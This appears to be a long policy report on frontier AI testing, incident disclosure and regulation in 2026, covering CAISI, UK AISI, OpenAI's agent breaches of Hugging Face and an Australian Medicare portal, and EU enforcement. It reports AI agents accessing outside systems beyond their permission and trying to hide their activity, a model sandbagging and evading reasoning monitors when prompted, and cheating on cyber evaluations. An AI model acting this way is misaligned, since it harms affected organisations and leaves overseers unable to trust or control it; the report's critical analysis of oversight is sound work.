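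A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is. A model can also sandbag, or deliberately do badly. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when pushed to evade its monitors. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning where a monitor could read it. These tests show that Astra can hide its abilities when prompted, but they are not evidence that it has done so on its own, and OpenAI's other tests found it more respectful of security limits. Still, the sandbagging results weaken any safety argument that depends on a low score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now acknowledges that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

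Most of these evaluations also provide little information about how a company runs its systems. A model's hacking score doesn't show whether its developer has left a test environment connected to the internet, or whether anyone reads the alerts at night. Testers are beginning to examine these practices. In July 2026, UK AISI described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models. A government that wanted a complete assessment would also need to inspect the company's operations, which is closer to what an auditor does.

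Secrecy makes all of these limits harder to judge. Some test questions have to stay classified, but the administration has also withheld the rules for testing. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records about the August testing framework, but then declined to produce key documents. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell how long or how rigorously a model that "passed" was tested.

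### Records that would show whether testing prevents harm

A list of fixes shows that testing changes products, but showing that it prevents harm would require knowing what would have happened without the testing. Three kinds of records would help establish that.

The simplest way to track what joint testing finds and changes is a dated log of every evaluation. It would record when the testers got the model and which version they had. For each weakness, it would record when the testers reported it, how serious it was, whether the developer's own staff already knew about it, when the developer fixed it, and whether a second test confirmed the fix. Comparing the log with a company's launch records would show how often the company released a model with a serious weakness still unfixed.

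Developers' own monitoring could supply more direct evidence. After fixing a weakness, a developer can record attempts to exploit it and check whether they come from testers, curious customers or criminals. If criminals keep trying an attack that a government team reported and the developer blocked, the testing probably prevented some harm. If attackers mostly succeed with methods that no tester had found, the testers are looking for the wrong weaknesses.

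The two institutes could also estimate how many weaknesses they miss by testing the same product separately. Suppose CAISI finds 20 weaknesses and UK AISI finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. CAISI has found two thirds of the weaknesses UK AISI found. If it also found two thirds of all the weaknesses that exist, there are about 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five for an attacker to discover. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss subtle weaknesses. The institutes would have to stop sharing results until both had finished, which would delay some fixes, but they could publish the totals without describing any of the weaknesses.

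## Did voluntary reporting work in the AI incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents they were training or testing had entered other organisations' computers without being told to. The agents escaped from the companies' own research systems, which government testers don't normally inspect. Often only the developer had the records needed to explain what had happened, so everyone else depended on it to notice and report the problem.

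### When each party found out

OpenAI had the most cases and has published the most about them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an almost day-by-day account of how its agents got into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For the Australian cases, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists when OpenAI told each agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

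| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the affected party learned | When the government learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | From July 10 | July 19 and 20, though one team saw early signs in late May | By July 16, when it announced the attack | No later than the public | The attack on July 16, OpenAI's part in it on July 21 |
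| An OpenAI model enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | OpenAI's email arrived on September 10, and staff saw it on September 11 | The prime minister's office about September 19 | September 23 |
| OpenAI models access the sites of three other Australian agencies, in one case without getting past the controls | June | Mid-August | September 10, 18 and 24 | The agencies are themselves public bodies | OpenAI named them on September 28 |
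| Anthropic and Meta models enter outside systems | During testing before release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood its part in the Hugging Face attack. Its monitoring raised an alert on July 19, staff connected it to the attack on July 20, and the company admitted responsibility the next day. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI's first account was incomplete. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Its full report of August 26 revealed many more details, including that some agents had tried to hide what they were doing (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) summarises it).

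Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases only after this attack. OpenAI's admission may have prompted them to search their records, or to disclose something they already knew. The first explanation reflects better on them, but either way, much of the industry's openness followed from a single attack that the victim had noticed.

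### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Australian case is a better test of voluntary reporting because the victim had not noticed the intrusion. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model by giving it research questions. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. One question was about how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, so it got into the non-public part of a statistics service belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

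OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the Medicare breach. After the Hugging Face attack, it began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded the breach by August 12. It then waited 29 days before telling Australia. The company says it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies largely on reporting by the Guardian.

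The notice was still inaccurate after the extra four weeks. OpenAI wrote in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By September 28, when it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved, as Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. OpenAI may have learned this between the two dates. Even so, the agency needed to know as early as possible, because a stolen credential works until its owner changes it.

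The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff took almost 36 hours to see it. They confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI had missed an easier way to report the breach. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned it.

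The tabled messages show that after senior officials learned of the breach, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 23 and called it "obviously unacceptable", as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Six days later he told reporters that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

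OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would now notify affected parties immediately. It was also checking its agents' activity back to November 2025 for other breaches. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner", according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Orr said Anthropic had found no Australian cases, so his claim cannot be checked against one.

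### Warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the attacks, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard carries its story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and had slowed some of its AI development, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

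OpenAI's own report supports what the employees said about the monitoring. The company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run that software on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

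The two accounts differ about why the company missed the danger. The Times describes executives who heard a warning and put the schedule first, while OpenAI describes a failure to pass on information. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant this was and let the evaluations resume. Both accounts could be true, because the employees' emails were about monitoring in general, while the team in May had seen particular agents misbehave.

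Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of two people who made many of the company's daily security decisions. Brockman signed the White House accord on the day the story appeared. Two employees said managers had already ignored the kind of warning that the accord's internal teams are supposed to give.

### The pauses and new controls

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). When OpenAI published its report eight days later, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also locked away the weights of the model that contributed most to the Hugging Face attack.

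The company introduced several controls:

- It isolates risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems.
- It monitors the written reasoning of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above whenever they use tools in training or evaluation.
- After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The second pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted from September 20 to October 1 and followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company had described its new controls less than four weeks earlier and was still installing some of them, so they had not closed every gap. But OpenAI's response had improved since May, when a team saw agents reach the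 internet and the work continued. The company has since removed live internet access from frontier training and built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

These pauses are some of the best evidence for voluntary restraint, since OpenAI says they caused expensive delays to its research. But they are hard to judge from outside because OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it was safe to start again. The August pause did not stop the company from releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, only 16 days after announcing it, and outsiders can't tell whether the launch would have come sooner without the pause.

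### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI had brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate why its agents behaved as they did. The groups published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. On September 12, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

Less than three weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of violations, but did not disclose what they were or connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 9 the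 company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and says she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

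In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about Astra to The Information. They also worry that the company will use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access.

Because OpenAI has not published its evidence, outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company may have good reasons to punish someone for sharing confidential material, even with a trusted evaluator. Wang's explanation has nothing to do with METR, so the three cases should not be treated as one. But the dispute weakens voluntary reporting whichever side is right. The letter describes rules for working with outsiders that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation, and employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably tell an evaluator less.

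SB 53 might not solve this, because its whistleblower protection covers reports to officials or to people with authority inside the company, and METR is neither. It is unclear whether any of the three could bring a claim on other grounds.

### How voluntary were the disclosures?

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can point out that OpenAI searched billions of old runs, found breaches that no victim had reported, and told the victims. It also invited outside investigators and let them publish. In September it released six more cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A company that wanted only to limit the damage would not have needed to do most of this.

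Critics can reply that OpenAI controlled the timing throughout. It began the search only after the Hugging Face attack had made the subject public, and it wrote the framework that decides which incidents it reports. It told the Medicare agency a month after finding the breach, and named all four Australian agencies only after the government had gone public. These facts show that a victim could not count on hearing from OpenAI promptly, though they don't show that OpenAI intended to hide anything.

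The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that OpenAI will disclose embarrassing incidents without a clear legal duty to do so, at least when it's already under scrutiny. There is much less evidence that companies report quickly. Anthropic's and Meta's cases would help answer that question if they were matched with the dates when each company first noticed the problem.

The existing testing agreements did not prevent the attacks. The government's 2025 tests of OpenAI's models examined product safeguards, many of which OpenAI left off in its internal evaluations. When OpenAI later added the normal ChatGPT instructions and controls to a similar test, its models were up to 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. The government testers may therefore have done their work well and still learned little about this danger. SB 53, in force since January, did not prevent the attacks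 either.

### What the reporting laws would have changed

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, so it imposed no duty in any of these cases. The dates below are when reports would have been due under its 72-hour deadline and the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 if both laws had been in force and had covered both incidents.

| | Hugging Face attack | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI knew | July 20 | August 12 at the latest |
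| When OpenAI told someone outside | July 21 | September 10 |
| California's deadline | August 4 | August 27 |
| New York's deadline | July 23 | August 15 |
| Compared with what OpenAI did | It was 14 days ahead of California's deadline and 2 ahead of New York's | It was 14 days behind California's deadline and 26 behind New York's |

The Medicare breach was probably not reportable under California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a loss of control counts under the law only if it hurts someone. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe. New York's amended law is similar, so the breach was probably not reportable there either.

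The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover it, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. But the law's rule on models that deceive their developers might apply, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity, and the company was testing their hacking skills rather than their honesty. A prosecutor could argue that this was enough, but OpenAI could answer that the rule also requires a higher risk of catastrophe, and that breaking into a software company, however serious, does not show one. The prosecutor's argument also assumes that the internal model was trained with enough computing power for the law to apply.

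If the deception rule did apply, the reporting deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. If a court decided that this happened in late May, when OpenAI's team first saw the agents misbehaving, California's deadline would have fallen around mid-June, about a month before the attack. A report by then would have warned state officials, though SB 53 gives them no power to stop a test. This is the most speculative reading, since it is doubtful that what the team saw in May already met the definition of a reportable incident.

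Even a timely report might not have reached the people who needed it. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and the developer doesn't have to tell the victim, so OpenAI could have fully complied while Services Australia remained unaware. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't get the reports through records requests, and the versions that go to the legislature and governor may leave out trade secrets.

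OpenAI's email reached Australia 84 days after the breach. If California's and New York's laws had covered the breach and required OpenAI to notify Services Australia directly, California's deadline would have cut the delay to 70 days and New York's to 58. Neither would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, because both deadlines start when the developer learns of it. A duty to monitor internal tests could have saved more time than a shorter deadline.

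OpenAI now wants stricter reporting rules. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would also support mandatory breach reporting there and in other countries.

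## Can government testers stay competent and independent?

Voluntary cooperation, licensing and co-regulation all depend on a government agency that understands frontier models and can report bad news about them. Under voluntary cooperation, the agency's experts need to notice when companies stop cooperating. Under licensing, they would decide which models are safe to release, and under co-regulation they would have to recognise a weak safety framework. Incident reports are also of little use if nobody in government can understand them. In 2026 CAISI was short of money, lost two directors between April and July, and stopped publishing most of its findings.

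### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The UK AI Security Institute gets about eight times as much, and American proposals to narrow the gap vary widely.

| Budget | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363, a House bill that would make it permanent | $20 million |
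| CAISI under the White House's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million |
| CAISI's true needs, as estimated by Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | About $100 million |

Both parties seem willing to spend more. The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously in June. He proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it because he could not yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

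If each employee costs $250,000 in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The White House's request would add $16 million and 34 posts for AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

Even with the money, CAISI would struggle to hire. Kratsios said people who can test these models could easily earn more at private companies, and he wants to bring them in for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. Staff have also had little job security. In March 2025 most were still on probation, the early period of a federal job when dismissal is easier, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025).

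Underfunded tests tend to understate a model's dangerous abilities, because a tester that can afford only a few short attempts is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one the model lacks.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director and lost the job after four days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising where he had worked. At the time, the administration was fighting Anthropic in court. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

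Burns had an ordinary conflict of interest, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. But he could have recused himself from those tests and still led the rest of CAISI's work. His removal is also consistent with the White House distrusting anyone from a company it was fighting.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. When CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May, Fall said, "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI," according to Axios. He resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST in the spring, took over CAISI as well. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done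 so by early November.

### The halt to public reports

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June executive order (Amrith Ramkumar, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

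Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Her answer explains why several agencies were involved, but not why one of them had to stop publishing.

The halt also conflicted with the administration's budget request. In April, the administration had asked Congress for an extra $5 million for CAISI's work on "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models", as the House Science Committee notes.

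In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) accepted the security concerns and welcomed the NSA's role, but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

In July, after the halt, CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, written with the UK AI Security Institute. This counts against the security explanation for the halt. Anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3 and run it without safeguards, so telling attackers about its abilities was arguably riskier than describing a closed American model. CAISI may have made the exception simply because of the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

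### Closer to the White House

Reuters, citing The Information, reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

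A White House official explained the October plan to The Information, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. This argument has some merit, because CAISI cannot stop a release, and testers who find a serious danger need to reach someone who can act. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. That money would have to come from outside Kratsios's own office, which has a budget of about $8 million and 33 posts.

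Critics worry that officials will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has done so. Still, the White House has praised the industry's self-policing and made American leadership in AI a priority, so it has reasons to dislike a report that an American model is unsafe. Informal reporting makes interference harder to detect, because a remark in a meeting, unlike a written order to change a finding, may leave no record for Congress to demand.

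It has also become harder to tell who is in charge of CAISI. Raman runs it as acting director, Lutnick runs its parent department, and Kratsios and Cairncross help manage it. In October, Trump also made Jay Clayton his "AI czar" to coordinate the government's work on AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). If CAISI tests a model badly or withholds a warning, each of these officials can blame another.

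CAISI's scientists have also lost some written protection. On August 19 the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The old text committed the department to protecting data from suppression, delay and alteration, and provided for independent review of its methods, according to a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

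The change probably had nothing to do with AI. It came a day after the Census Bureau issued a disputed report on noncitizen voting. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) tied that report to a think tank aligned with Trump. But the policy covers the whole department, and a letter from a Democratic senator (Wyden, 2026) lists NIST among the bodies at risk. A CAISI researcher whose superior wants to delay a finding can no longer cite the ban on political interference.

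### A testing framework that only some companies have read

The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models by August 1, as the June order required. Two days later an official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The tests and thresholds are classified. Although the framework itself is not classified, the White House would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

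In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed the framework for selected companies in August and had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that the secrecy strengthened the largest developers, because everyone else had to prepare for a review without knowing the rules.

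There are good reasons to keep parts of the system secret besides the danger that test questions could help an attacker. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer or fail them, which makes the score a poor guide to the model's real ability. If the threshold were public, a developer could also tune a model to score just below it.

These are reasons to classify the tests and thresholds, but they don't apply to most of what an outsider would want to know, such as how long the government keeps a model, which officials can use it, whether a developer can challenge a decision, and what happens after a bad result. The government could publish these rules without revealing the tests, just as universities publish their exam rules without releasing the questions in advance.

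Letting companies read the draft is also hard to reconcile with the worry about cheating, because those companies are among those with the most to gain from gaming the tests. The draft may have left out anything that would help them cheat, but then the White House could probably publish the same version.

### Who checks the NSA?

Secrecy makes mistakes in the tests harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists worries about letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and apply it, and even a director acting in good faith could miss a dangerous model. If the tests measure how well a single AI agent can hack, a model that is dangerous mainly when hundreds of agents work together could score below the threshold. The director would then declare it not covered, and the developer would have no reason to offer the government its 30 days of access. The tests are classified, so outside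 experts who might have spotted the gap wouldn't have seen them.

The Treasury and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, help the director set the threshold, but neither may be much of a check on the director. The Treasury's expertise is mainly in finance. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since Trump took office. CISA's acting director planned to hire about 300. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that such cuts and the administration's openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI.

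The Federation of American Scientists proposes independent federal assessors and also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. At present, a hospital network or power company that the government rejects cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked the right connections. The federation accepts that an outside assessor would take extra time and resources, but thinks this is manageable.

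### How a tester might go soft

Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In AI testing, this could begin with access, because testers need a developer's consent to examine a closed model before its release. Suppose a tester expects to examine ten more models from a developer and thinks a harsh public report carries a 20% risk of losing access to all of them. Publishing the report would then lose it two future tests on average. An honest official could decide to tone down one finding to keep the chance of catching something worse later.

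This pressure has limits because developers also want the government's expertise and contracts. The risk of losing access may therefore be small, but officials who fear it could still be too cautious.

Testing agencies also depend on the industry for staff. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, and Kratsios's tours of duty would send many of them back. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason not to embarrass it. An agency that refused to hire anyone with such ties would lose much of the expertise it needs to find flaws.

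The industry's goodwill has also helped CAISI survive. In early 2025 its staff expected cuts from DOGE, the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk, but escaped them partly because of support from Congress and the technology industry, Axios reported. Musk's own company, xAI, signed an agreement to work with CAISI while DOGE threatened its future. The next year OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI. These companies may sincerely want a competent tester, but an agency that needs their help to survive a budget fight will find it harder to criticise them.

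The theory then requires officials to give in, which is the step with the least evidence. They could do so without lying, by cutting a test short, calling a weakness moderate instead of serious, or holding a report until the launch publicity had faded. There is no public case of either institute doing this under pressure from a developer. The British institute's report on GPT-6 Astra's attempted supply-chain attacks was unfavourable to OpenAI.

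Finally, outsiders must be unable to notice. The halt to CAISI's reports has made this much more likely in the United States, because researchers can no longer compare CAISI's findings on American models with their own. By most accounts the halt came from the White House, not the companies. Independence from politicians is a separate problem from independence from developers, and the treatment of Burns shows that political pressure can hurt a developer as well as help it.

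### What a law would and would not change

If Congress required developers to hand over their models, a government tester could publish a harsh finding without losing access to the developer's next model. That would be a considerable advantage over the present voluntary agreements, especially for a small agency that depends on every partner.

Binding regulation would do much less about staff, money and politics. A statutory regulator has to hire from the same small group of experts, and Congress decides each year how much it can spend. Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a later Congress could still leave it with too little money to test anything. CISA lost almost a third of its workforce even though it was established by law. Regulators with firm legal powers can also come to rely on the companies they oversee, as aviation authorities do when they let manufacturers'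 employees certify parts of an aircraft.

Giving CAISI more power may even make capture more likely. Today a company that influences CAISI gets a more favorable report, which it could probably do without. If CAISI could block a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the company would have far more reason to lobby it, hire its staff or complain to the president.

Supporters of binding law can reasonably answer that legal duties make failure easier to see and challenge. CAISI's testing agreements and the June order did not require it to publish its evaluations, so officials could stop the reports with an instruction. If a statute had required a summary of each evaluation within 60 days, officials would have needed a legal reason to withhold it, which Congress or a court could have examined. Binding law would help most if it applied to the testers as well as the companies.

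### Safeguards for either system

Several protections would be useful whether testing stays voluntary or becomes compulsory.

| Safeguard | What it would make harder | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, and give the full version to Congress in secret | Burying an awkward result | A summary could point attackers to an unfixed weakness |
| Publish the testing procedure but classify the questions and thresholds | Giving large developers an advantage over small ones | Foreign governments learn how the review works |
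| Let one body set the threshold and another apply it | Hiding a mistake or a favour | The review takes longer and needs more experts |
| Keep staff away from tests of a recent employer, and make them wait before joining a company they have tested | Going easy on an old or future employer | Hiring becomes harder |
| Guarantee the tester's budget for several years | Using cuts to punish it | Congress has less control if it performs badly |
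| Have a second institute test the same models | Muting a finding at one institute | Developers and governments have to agree to share access |

The administration could adopt several of these measures without Congress. It could publish the unclassified framework now and let CAISI resume its reports, delaying each one so developers can fix the flaws first. The delay need not be long, since OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

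Congress would have to provide the steady budget. It could use general tax revenue or charge large developers a fee, as New York plans to do for its new office. A fee carries fairly little risk of capture if the law fixes the amount and companies have to pay it regardless of what the testers find. Voluntary contributions would be much riskier, because a developer could stop paying after a bad report.

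A second institute would be the best protection against political pressure, because a White House that could silence CAISI would have no authority over the British testers. But developers now decide what the British institute sees. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, it ruled out a second opinion from abroad before launch. The two governments could make shared access a standard term of their testing agreements, so that a company that objected would at least have to state its objection.

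## Do binding rules bind, and what do they cost?

A company can ignore a law, read it narrowly or comply only on paper, just as it can with a voluntary promise. The government that passed the law can also weaken it. The European Union offers the best test of binding rules because it has the widest legal powers over frontier models, though it has been able to use those powers for only four months.

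### Four months of enforcement in Brussels

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not punish violations for the first year. Its AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose the Act's fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, wherever the company is based. CAISI and its British counterpart have no such power over a developer that refuses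 to work with them.

The staff is small for this job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. That is about as many as CAISI's $10 million could pay for. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

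The Commission made its first regulatory move in August by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. By mid-October it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The case allows a rare direct comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure, but outsiders don't yet know whether the compulsory disclosures were any better.

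Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

The sequence of a year of talks, then questions, then perhaps a formal case resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. In July a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Under their theory, dialogue works when companies believe a penalty will follow if it fails, and the Commission has not yet shown that one will.

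The European procedure is also slow. If a case opens in December, about five months will have passed since OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. The American export controls on Anthropic's models took effect at once, though Anthropic said the government gave it no details of its concern. The European procedure at least gives a company questions it can answer. But developers replace their models every few months, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company under investigation can say it has shut the model down and now uses another. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes him as saying that the more important question is which powers could prevent the next incident.

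### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company places something on the market. The Commission answers that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

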